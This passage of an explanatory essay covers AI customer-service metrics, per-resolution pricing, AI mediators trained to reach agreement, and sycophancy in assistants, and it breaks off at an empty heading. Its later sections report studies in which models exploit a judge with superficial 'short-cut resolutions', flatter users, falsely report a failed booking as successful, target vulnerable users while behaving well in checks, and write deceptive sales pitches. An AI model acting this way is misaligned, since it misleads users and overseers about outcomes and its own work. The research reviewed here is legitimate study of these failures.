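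### What containment and resolution rates leave out

Colossus advised an adjuster, who then negotiated. Newer customer-service systems can deal with the customer directly, and companies often judge them by how rarely a member of staff has to step in. Definitions vary, but the usual measures are roughly these:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Containment rate | Contacts that end without staff ÷ all contacts the system receives |
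| Deflection rate | Contacts steered away from staff ÷ all contacts that staff would otherwise have handled |
| Resolution rate | Contacts counted as resolved ÷ all contacts the system handles |

The deflection rate depends on a guess about how many people would otherwise have contacted staff. The resolution rate depends on what the company counts as resolved. The containment rate is easier to calculate, but it doesn't distinguish a customer who got a refund from one who gave up.

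Suppose an airline receives 1,000 refund claims, 300 of them valid. Its system closes 700 claims without involving staff. Staff handle the other 300 and pay all the valid ones among them.

| | Every valid claim paid | Half the valid claims abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Claims ended without staff | 700 | 700 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 70% |
| Valid claims paid | 300 | 150 |
| Valid claims abandoned | 0 | 150 |

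If the average valid claim is worth $200, the airline keeps $30,000 that it owes to the 150 people who gave up. A manager who sees only the containment rate will think the two systems perform equally well. One who also sees the cost of refunds may prefer the system in which more people abandon valid claims, even if nobody designed it to wear them down.

A better measure is the share of valid claims that the company fails to pay, which is zero in one case and 50 per cent in the other. Calculating it is expensive because someone must decide which claims were valid. But the company could ask trained staff to re-examine a random sample of the claims its system had ended. If half the valid claims had been abandoned, about 21 in every 100 sampled claims would be valid and unpaid. An ordinary satisfaction survey could miss many of these claims because people who have given up may not answer it.

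### Charging for each resolution

Some vendors charge for their systems by the resolution. Intercom, a San Francisco software company, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers customers' questions for other businesses. According to Fin's pricing page, Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution beyond a monthly allowance. It also charges for some handovers that a business has set up in advance, in which Fin completes a procedure and then passes the customer to staff.

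If Fin gives an answer and the customer does not reply for 24 hours, Intercom records an "assumed resolution" and charges the same as if the customer had confirmed that the answer helped. This applies even if the customer leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. In April 2025 Intercom called confirmed resolutions "hard" and assumed ones "soft".

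A smaller vendor, SparrowDesk, charges $0.70 on similar terms but treats late replies differently:

| What the customer does after an answer | Fin | SparrowDesk |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that it helped | Charge | Charge |
| Says nothing for 24 hours | Charge | Charge |
| Asks for a person and reaches one | No charge | No charge |
| Comes back for more help after 24 hours | Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation | The charge stands |

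Intercom's rule on late replies is fairer, because it gives the company a reason to care whether an answer worked. But if a customer gives up on the chat and phones the business instead, the charge would apparently stand, because the customer has not returned to the same conversation. By September 2026 Intercom had also said that silence after a clarifying question from Fin does not count, an exception that was not on Fin's pricing page in May.

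Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a marketing page by Intercom's billing provider, describes Fin as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. This contradicts Intercom's own rules. The difference could be large, although the only figure here comes from one business. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a discussion on Intercom's forum, a user reported in January 2025 that customers confirmed a resolution in close to 30 per cent of cases. The user also called "assumed resolution" a misnomer.

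In the refund example, if Intercom counted all 700 claims that ended without staff involvement as resolutions, the airline would owe it $693 at $0.99 each. The bill would be the same whether the airline had paid every valid claim or 150 customers had given up. In the second case, $148.50 of the bill would be for the customers who gave up.

American mediators' standards discourage fees that depend on the result. Fin is not a neutral mediator, and a business may pay by result for work done on its behalf, as claimants do when they hire a lawyer for a contingent fee. But a customer who asks whether they can get a refund may expect an accurate answer about the rules, especially if the business presents Fin as a source of help.

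Intercom earns more when a conversation with Fin ends without a person taking over, whether Fin grants or refuses the refund. Its interest therefore resembles that of a mediator who gets a flat bonus for any agreement. The airline, which chooses the vendor and pays the bill, may have little reason to object if some valid claims are dropped, and its customers, who would have reason to, cannot replace Fin.

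The pricing rule gives Intercom an incentive, but it does not show that the company trains Fin to discourage claims or that many customers give up. Businesses can tell Fin to hand a frustrated customer to staff, and Intercom does not charge for those conversations. A vendor that charged for every conversation would avoid the bias towards assumed resolutions, but it would be paid even when its answers were useless. Charging only for confirmed resolutions would be safer, though customers who get what they wanted often leave without confirming it.

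### Klarna and the case for automation

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported early results from a large AI system. According to CX Dive, the system handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in less than two minutes on average. By 2025 Klarna was also reporting that response times had improved by 82 per cent and repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent.

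In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost in organising its customer service, and that this had lowered quality. He announced new investment in human support. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him as wanting customers to know that "there will be always a human if you want". Klarna was testing a group of remote workers who could eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

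Klarna corrected course but did not abandon AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still "very much" putting AI first, and the system was still handling two-thirds of inquiries. Klarna's figures are self-reported and do not measure how many customers with a valid complaint failed to get what they were owed. The fall in repeat issues is the most relevant figure, since people whose problem remains often come back, but repeat contacts also fall when people give up.

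Companies nevertheless have a good case for automation. A system that answers in two minutes at midnight can help someone who works during office hours or can't face a long wait on the phone. Waiting also makes people abandon valid claims, since a customer owed $15 may reasonably decide that the refund isn't worth 40 minutes on hold. A business, for its part, may find that a $15 complaint costs more to investigate than to ignore.

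Suppose that 150 of the 300 people with valid claims go unpaid under the airline's new system. That is a bad result, but still an improvement if 200 of the 300 used to give up while waiting on the telephone. If only 50 did, the system has made matters worse. Klarna's response times fit the hopeful account, but it is impossible to tell which account is right without knowing how many valid claims went unpaid before and after the change.

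Lower costs can also benefit customers who never make a claim, if competition forces the company to pass on the savings. This is a fair argument for saving staff time, but a much weaker one for not paying valid claims, because customers who gave up on their claims would then be subsidising everyone else's fares.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers. According to its chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date of their ticket. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that passengers could not apply after travelling.

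Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights in both directions and asked for a partial refund within the week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree. The airline argued that it had offered a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill. Moffatt said they had not accepted it.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it owed Moffatt a duty of care and had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for everything on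 its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

The small claims decision does not bind other courts, but it gave customers a public answer to an argument other companies might have tried. There would have been no ruling if Moffatt had settled for the coupon.

Moffatt had an unusually good case for a customer, with a screenshot of a clear promise and the persistence to pursue it for fifteen months. The decision offers less protection against a chatbot that wrongly denies a refund. A customer who believes the denial has no reason to sue and may never learn it was wrong. Even one who finds out has to decide whether a few hundred dollars is worth the trouble of a hearing.

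### Spain's right to reach a person

Spain has tried to solve part of this problem with a customer service law, Law 10/2025, which came into force on 28 December 2025. It covers suppliers of basic services such as water, electricity, transport and post, and other large companies that sell to consumers. It also covers banks and telephone companies, though mainly where the rules for their industries leave gaps.

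Companies may still use AI, but the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) explains that they may not use answering machines or similar devices as their only form of customer service. A customer who asks for a person must be able to speak to one by telephone, on average within three minutes in at least 95 per cent of cases, and can then ask for a supervisor. The law firm Garrigues advises that chatbots and telephone menus must let people ask for personal help from the start.

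The deadline for companies to comply is less clear. The preamble published by Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), Spain's official gazette, gives them six months to adapt, but *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, by the certification company Kiwa, gives the deadline as 28 December 2026. It also lists a limit of 15 working days for dealing with complaints, or five if the company has charged someone wrongly.

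These rules should help people who know something has gone wrong and want to dispute it. A company could no longer keep them stuck with a chatbot to raise its containment rate. The rules may also help people who find automated systems hard to use. When discussing banks, Spanish legislators noted that older people, people on lower incomes and residents of small towns tend to have weaker digital skills.

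The law requires annual audits by accredited firms to check that companies' published measurements of service quality are reliable. These audits can show whether people reached an agent within three minutes, but not whether the agent gave them the right answer. Human agents work for the same company as the chatbot and may follow the same refund policy. Agents whose managers judge them by how quickly they end calls also have a reason to prefer customers who give up.

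## AI mediators rewarded for agreement

Intercom's Fin answers customers on behalf of the company that uses it. An AI mediator is supposed to favour neither side, but its developers have to decide how to measure success, and agreements are the easiest thing to count.

Software has helped settle disputes since the 1990s. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, describe how eBay built an early system for buyers and sellers who could not practically go to court over a small sum. Such systems later spread to courts, which use them for small claims, family cases and evictions. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can also write the messages a mediator would send.

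In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) gave one of these models 50 invented disputes. Evaluators who did not know who had written each message rated the model's as good as or better than a person's in 84 per cent of cases. But neither the evaluators nor the people who wrote the human messages had mediation experience. In one dispute, A wanted B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refused and made fun of A. The person writing as mediator told B to delete it because keeping it without A's consent was illegal. The evaluator preferred the model's message, a suggestion that B post a different picture they would both enjoy. The person may have been wrong about the law, but A would not learn from the model's friendlier message that there was a legal question.

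### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports a test of an AI mediator in live disputes. The researchers recruited 164 people to play an online seller. The buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, thinks the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. A language model played the buyer every time, because human buyers do not always get angry and the researchers wanted disputes that needed a mediator.

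Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human novice recruited online, and the rest had no mediator. The AI mediator combined two models. The smaller model read each new message and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. If the score was above seven, the larger model wrote to both parties. It was instructed to stay neutral and guide them to a voluntary agreement. Both the AI and human mediators could see how much each party cared about each issue, which a mediator normally has to find out by asking.

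| Mediator | Disputes | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

These differences are not significant. If the mediator had no effect at all, chance would produce differences this large about half the time.

The AI did mediate differently, however, suggesting a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. In one dispute it offered the parties either a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey or a partial refund if the buyer kept it. A human mediator told the parties only that both would have to compromise. Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI intervened but not after a human did. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters, even for anger.

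The AI's advantage over the human mediators grew when the two sides cared about different things. In those disputes, sellers scored more points with the AI. The combined score of both sides followed a similar pattern but narrowly missed statistical significance. This supports a main argument for mediation, that it can find terms that suit both sides better than splitting the difference. But the human mediators were beginners and only one party was human, so the experiment cannot show how the AI would compare with a professional in a dispute between two people.

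### When walking away scores zero

Before the session, each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each one mattered. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra, depending on the points they won. If either side walked away, both scored zero and nobody got a bonus, so refusing a bad deal could never count as a success. The human mediators could also earn a bonus, of between $1.50 and $3, only if the two sides reached an agreement.

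In a real dispute, a seller who walks away keeps the money, and his review of the buyer stays up. The average seller gave 39 points to avoiding a refund, 30 to getting the buyer's review removed, 16 to keeping his own review up and 15 to an apology. The researchers assigned the buyer 57 points for a refund, 16 for removal of the seller's review, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 for an apology. The table applies these values to outcomes in which neither side apologises.

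| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 73 | 30 | 103 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed | 44.5 | 49.5 | 94 |
| Walking away, as the experiment scored it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking away, if there is no refund and both reviews stay up | 14 | 55 | 69 |

The full refund has the highest total, and on the experiment's scoring it gains the seller 30 points. But if walking away is really worth 55 to him, he loses 25 by agreeing. Even the partial refund leaves him slightly worse off. Both losses assume that the buyer wouldn't take a further step that makes walking away worth less to the seller, such as asking a bank to reverse the payment.

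Hale and Gratch gave the AI instructions but did not train it on these scores, so their results cannot show how a reward for agreement would affect a mediator. The human mediators' fee did depend on the result, an arrangement American standards discourage, and their disputes ended in impasse most often. But these mediators were novices, so this is weak evidence of how such a fee would affect a skilled mediator.

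### A mediator trained to resolve disputes

In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an AI mediator with a reward. They took 972 cases from 15 Chinese books on mediation and used language models to turn them into dialogues. Most of the cases concerned neighbours, work, family, or estates and land.

Before each message, the mediator chooses one of 11 strategies, most of which come from official manuals for Chinese mediators. One is to enlist friends, relatives or social groups, as Chinese judges may also do. Another is to stay vague about minor issues to protect the parties' dignity. In the example, the mediator tells a Mr Wu that young couples often argue and there is no need to dwell on who is right. That may be sensible after a quarrel about housework, but not if one of them hit the other. Other strategies include explaining the law, praising someone for being reasonable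 and asking one party to see the other's side.

Wei and colleagues first trained a small model to copy the strategies in the reconstructed cases. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that score higher. The small model chose a strategy, a larger one wrote the message, and other language models played the parties. After each of the mediator's messages, another model answered a multiple-choice question about whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or reached an explicit resolution. The reward was this answer, converted to a number and averaged over several attempts. The question did not cover whether the terms were fair.

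The researchers also tracked each party's attitude on a four-level scale, from denying any responsibility or continuing to insist on their own view at the bottom to explicitly accepting the resolution at the top. The last column below shows how many levels the parties moved up on average.

| Training | Disputes resolved | Average length in turns | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 12.6 | 0.80 |
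| Copying strategies | 76.9% | 11.6 | 0.97 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 10.3 | 0.99 |

Reinforcement learning raised the settlement rate by 14 percentage points but barely changed how far the parties moved towards acceptance. Wei and colleagues note that the reward contained no explicit signal about the parties' attitudes. The reported settlement rate may be too high, because a language model that judged progress in training also decided whether the test disputes had ended successfully.

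They found that AI mediators sometimes exploited this judge by reaching a superficial agreement without dealing with every claim, which they call "short-cut resolution". In their example, Mr Li's two cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog, then bit and scratched her legs when she kicked them. She wanted him to pay all her medical costs. In one simulation, Mr Li and Mrs Qiu both accepted that he would pay part. In the other, the mediator announced that they had agreed to compromise when Mr Li had admitted only partial responsibility and Mrs Qiu still wanted a fair share of her costs. The mediator's closing summary named no amount in either simulation, yet both simulations earned a final reward of 1.0.

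The second simulation shows that the judge can mistake an unfinished dispute for a resolved one. It does not show that training taught a mediator to exploit this mistake, because it used ChatGPT, which the researchers had not trained on this reward. A system that learns by trial and error could well find such a weakness, much as Chinese courts with a mediation target learned to use the discretion in the scoring rules.

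The attitude scale did detect the difference, with an average change of 3.0 in the first simulation and 1.5 in the second. But it measures movement towards acceptance, whatever the terms are. Mrs Qiu reached the top of the scale by giving up part of her claim. If she was entitled to all her costs and had held out for them, she would have stayed near the bottom.

Wei and colleagues asked evaluators whether the agreements in the reconstructed cases complied with the law. They report no such check on the agreements their trained mediator obtained, and no measure of whether its terms were fair.

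### Simulated people who give in

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, examined how agreement and satisfaction can diverge. They used their program, AgentMediation, to generate more than 14,000 simulated mediations from 330 civil disputes in a database of China's Supreme People's Court. A mediation counted as successful if every party chose "accept" instead of "uncertain" or "reject". The parties also rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score out of 100. The researchers used a language model to rate, from the whole mediation, how far the parties had converged and how likely they were to go to court.

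The researchers then told the simulated parties to behave in particular ways. These are some of the results when all the parties in a dispute had the same instruction:

| Instruction to the parties | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Risk of litigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Put others' interests first | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| Meet in the middle | 99% | 58.7 | 75.3 | 19.3 |
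| Look for terms that suit everyone | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| Put your own interests first | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe the result for parties who put others first as "surface-level consensus", meaning that people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. They cite the gap between a consensus score of 75.5 and a satisfaction score of 53.4. But the two scores also differed by 16 points when the parties had no instructions, and the scales may not be comparable. Comparing the groups with each other is more useful. Parties who put others first agreed almost as often as those who met in the middle, but were about 5 points less satisfied. Their success rate was 15 points higher than that of parties who had no instructions, and their satisfaction was slightly lower.

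A reward based on the success rate would therefore hardly distinguish people who found good terms from people who gave in. A low risk of litigation is a similarly flawed measure of quality, since someone who gives up a strong claim is also unlikely to sue.

Giving in matters most when only one side does it. When one party put others first, the success rate was 88 per cent and average satisfaction was 54.2. But that average covers everyone in the dispute, so the satisfaction of those who got their way could mask the dissatisfaction of the person who conceded.

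All these scores warrant caution. The parties were simulations, and a model told to neglect its own interests may give low satisfaction ratings because they fit the role. A language model's satisfaction ratings also agreed poorly with those of legal experts (0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the experts agreed no better with one another.

The closest thing to an independent check on fairness was a comparison of 20 simulated mediations with versions written by legal experts. Expert raters saw no difference in awareness of fairness in 13 cases, preferred the human version in five and preferred the simulation in two. This result is mildly reassuring, but the ratings reflect how the mediator behaved more than what each party got.

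The simulated mediator was weaker on the law. The study's main model cited about 30 per cent of the legal provisions that human experts had listed, or 36 per cent with a search tool. Newer models may do better, but a party without a lawyer could have missed a good argument by relying on this one.

### Matching past settlements

Developers could instead reward a mediator for proposing figures close to those in real settlements. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, which had appeared by May 2025, a mediator reports using a language model to try to predict such figures from the papers in twelve anonymised disputes. Through a series of prompts, the model summarised each case, estimated the chances of different results at trial, calculated an expected value and suggested a settlement. Every suggestion was within 10 per cent of the figure the parties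 had agreed.

The mediator got this result after carefully refining the prompts, but describes no test on new cases. If the mediator used the same twelve disputes to refine the prompts, the match is partly a result of fitting the prompts to those disputes. The sample is also small, and the mediator does not explain in the post how they chose it.

A model that predicted settlements perfectly could still suggest unfair ones. In the earlier version of the wrist case without a contingent fee, the midpoint of the settlement range falls from $60,000 to $51,000 if the worker needs money for her rent. A model that came within 10 per cent of $51,000 would suggest between $45,900 and $56,100, which is less than her expected judgment of $60,000. If developers trained it on thousands of such settlements, it could suggest the same low figure to another worker who could easily pay her rent. Retuning Colossus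 to match Allstate's past settlements carried a similar risk.

The twelve disputes could also support a more favourable conclusion about these settlements. The prompts told the model to work from the likely result at trial, not from which side was short of money. If that calculation explains the match, these commercial parties had settled close to the expected judgment. The same may not be true of an injured worker, who is usually less able than a business to wait and pay for advice.

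The mediator doubted that people would trust a figure from an AI, and was building an experimental service, Claudius ADR, to gain their trust. It would show the parties a short report and then a more sophisticated analysis before offering to propose a settlement. A party could use the analysis to check the figure, but the analysis could also make a poor estimate more persuasive.

### AI mediation as a product

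Dyspute.ai sells an AI mediator called Adri. The company's founder, Renee Jackson, explains in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that she wanted to help people with disputes such as a withheld deposit or an unpaid refund, for which a human mediator often costs more than the claim is worth. Many of these people would otherwise have no mediator, which is a strong argument for a cheap service even if it is imperfect.

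Adri questions each party in a private chat and then immediately proposes terms. The parties can accept or reject them, make counteroffers or vote on revised proposals. Unlike in an ordinary mediator's proposal, each side can see how the other voted. Suppose Adri proposes that a landlord return $600 of a deposit, and the tenant accepts but the landlord refuses. Knowing that the tenant would take $600, the landlord can then offer $500. Jackson says the company tells users that their votes are visible, but a tenant who has never mediated may not see why that matters.

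Adri does not analyse the law or predict what a court would do. This avoids bad predictions, but a tenant who does not know how much of the deposit she could recover may have little to compare with Adri's proposal. Mediation providers have asked for a rough score for the strength of each claim. Jackson is wary of this, partly because language models tend to be too optimistic about anyone's case.

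The first version had no human involvement, and many testers said they would feel more comfortable with some. Since January 2026 the company has sold a rebuilt version to mediators and mediation organisations, who can read everything, including the private chats, and step in when they choose. The system alerts them when a party has been inactive for three days. Jackson suggests leaving cases alone if they are going smoothly. This saves mediators time, but a case in which someone quickly accepts a poor offer will also look smooth. The company's pilot programmes had only begun to produce data, so there is no independent evidence yet of how users fare.

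For *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates about how AI might help them. Sixteen were interested in an AI assistant that could support a session without taking it over. A divorce mediator thought AI could give people a realistic estimate of their chances, which she felt unable to do herself. Another had seen an AI system suggest a settlement figure that anchored the negotiation and stalled it.

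The researchers imagined three assistants to explore what could go wrong. They warn that a system whose developer charges per agreement may push for a quick settlement and favour the party that can decide fastest. In the wrist case that would probably be the insurer, whose claims manager can approve a payment while the worker is still trying to find out what her claim is worth. The researchers did not build or test any of the assistants, so this is a prediction based on incentives.

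Some of the mediators also defined success more broadly than a signed agreement. One described colleagues who agreed to disagree and went back to work with nothing in writing. Another intervened in a divorce because the husband wanted to leave his wife with nowhere to live, and persuaded him to accept fairer terms. A mediator rewarded only for agreement would count the first case as a failure, and would have had no reason to intervene in the second if the wife had been ready to sign.

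### What to reward instead

None of the studies described here trained the same mediator once to get agreements and once for a different goal, so they cannot show how much a reward for agreement changes a mediator's behaviour. They also did not compare the weaker party's terms with what a court would probably have ordered. Researchers could do both in simulations, because they can set in advance the strength of each claim and what each side would get without a deal.

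A simple improvement would be to count a justified impasse as a success and penalise an agreement that leaves someone worse off than no agreement. Suppose that in 70 of 100 simulated disputes some deal would benefit both sides, and in the other 30 none would. A careful mediator settles the 70 and lets the rest end in impasse. A pushy one settles the same 70 on good terms but also settles 20 of the others by misleading one side about its chances.

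| Reward | Careful mediator | Pushy mediator |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each agreement | 70 | 90 |
| One point for each good agreement or justified impasse, minus one for each harmful agreement | 100 | 60 |

This would discourage harmful agreements but would not ensure a fair division. In the original wrist case, any payment between $37,500 and $80,000 leaves both sides better off than a trial, so $38,000 would earn the same reward as $60,000. Developers could deduct points as the terms move away from the expected judgment, but the mediator would then steer people towards a judge's likely decision even if they preferred something else. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about clients who knowingly gave up some legal rights to leave an abusive marriage quickly. An AI mediator that lost points for helping them do so might keep them in a dispute they wanted to end.

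A reward for informed agreement would suit them better. After the parties agreed on terms, an independent adviser could tell each of them what a court might order, how long it would take and what it would cost, and then ask whether they still wanted the deal. The mediator would earn the reward only if both said yes. The clients leaving a violent marriage could confirm their choice, while a worker who had accepted too little because the mediator misled her could change her mind. A mediator trained this way would also have a reason to give people accurate information from the start, because a deal based on a mistake would probably fail the check. The mediator would still need to earn credit for justified impasses, or it would again do best by pressing for a deal.

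This reward would not remove pressure from outside the mediation, such as the worker's overdue rent. The check would also depend on good legal advice. If a language model gave that advice, it could make mistakes, or the mediator could exploit it. People would need to review a sample of the cases.

Developers could also avoid rewarding the result at all, just as human mediators charge by the hour. They could train the mediator to describe each side's position accurately, pass on offers faithfully and answer questions about the process. This should be easier to check than with a human mediator, because a text-based AI mediator can keep a complete record of what it told each party. In *Valchine*, the court had to rely on people's memories of what the mediator had said in private.

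## AI assistants trained on user approval

Training that rewards agreement can teach an AI mediator to push people into settling. But many people take their disputes to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which gets only their side of the story. Its developers may train it partly on whether users like its answers, which can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic assistant could make someone less willing to compromise.

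### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models available in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company uses reinforcement learning, as Wei and colleagues did for their mediator. The score for each response combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

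In an invented example, a claimant asks about her chances in court. An honest answer scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 for accuracy and 9 for approval. If accuracy makes up 80 per cent of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 8.2 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 7.0. In an early assessment, OpenAI thought something similar had happened because the update's combined changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company did not blame the ratings alone.

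Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, reproduced on its user forum).

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

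*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how often AI models side with users and how this affects people in a conflict. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the title and added an experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

Researchers tested 11 models between March and August 2025 and found that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but on average the models cleared them in 51 per cent of cases. Random guessing would have produced a similar result, so this test alone is not enough to tell flattery from poor judgment. The models' answers to general requests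 for advice are better evidence of a bias towards the user. Newer models may behave differently.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

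The effects were larger when people read about an imagined dispute and a single AI response to it. When they wrote to the other person, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault after an approving response, compared with 75 per cent after a disapproving one.

In the live experiment, people rated the approving chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reinforce the behaviour that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

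The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving version making people more apologetic. Reluctance to apologise is also not always a mistake, since some people in the live experiment may have been in the right.

These results apply most directly to quarrels between relatives, friends and neighbours. Suppose a father who has missed most of his visits tells an assistant about his working hours, and it replies that the absences were understandable. He may arrive at custody mediation less willing to offer the mother anything. But the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts and did not measure whether anyone reached a settlement, so it is uncertain how far flattery would change a dispute over money or custody.

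### What flattery does to a settlement

In the original wrist case, the worker has a 60 per cent chance of winning $100,000. If her assistant persuades her that the chance is 85 per cent, the least she will accept rises by $25,000. The insurer's staff could have a flattering assistant too.

| What each side believes about her chance of winning | Worker's floor | Insurer's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Both think it is 60% | $37,500 | $80,000 |
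| She thinks it is 85%, the insurer 60% | $62,500 | $80,000 |
| She thinks it is 85%, the insurer 35% | $62,500 | $55,000 |

In the last case there is no settlement range, so the claim goes to trial. Flattery can also hurt her when only she receives it. Suppose the insurer's final offer is $60,000, which would leave her $40,000 after her lawyer's fee. Because of the flattery, she refuses. A trial is actually worth $25,000 to her, so the flattery costs her $15,000 on average.

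Her confidence could also help her. An insurer willing to pay $80,000 might raise its offer if it believed she would go to trial, and she might more easily resist a mediator who understated her chances. But this protection is unreliable, because a sycophantic assistant would also encourage someone with a hopeless claim.

Sycophancy can also favor settlement. If the worker tells her assistant that she is exhausted and wants to take $25,000, it may call that a sensible choice, which is the same advice she would hear from a mediator who wanted a deal. Cheng and colleagues did not test such a case, but it fits the pattern of approving whatever the user has done or proposes to do.

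### Manipulation learned from ratings and sales

An earlier experiment had shown that training on approval could produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when they heard about the error, and they could not see what the tool had done. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel.

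In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, even when only 2 per cent of users would reward this. It identified those users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on a few ordinary conversations could easily have missed the problem.

As in the booking task, a client in a dispute may be unable to see whether an assistant has delivered her offer or filed her claim, and she may give it a good rating because it says it has. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and gave the vulnerable ones descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent. The experiment shows that a model can learn from ratings to deceive users, but not how often this happens with real users.

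In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches for products on Amazon, and simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches. They then trained each model on the pitches that customers preferred, and in some versions also taught it to predict the customers' reasons. They used another model to check whether the new pitches misrepresented the product.

El and Zou's headline result is that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods:

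| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, with customers' reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with customers' reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The increases are small in absolute terms. The 14 per cent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Qwen became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, so the results do not show that models consistently sell more by becoming less honest. But misleading pitches increased even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one example, a trained model invented the claim that a watch case was made of silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the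 untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

An insurer could train a claims assistant in a similar way, by rewarding messages that led claimants to accept its offers. If the assistant sent 100,000 messages, an increase like Llama's would mean about 320 more misleading ones, and a single false statement about a deadline could make someone lose a valid claim. But choosing between two advertisements is much simpler than negotiating a settlement, and a claimant's lawyer might catch the error.

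### Persuading someone to sign

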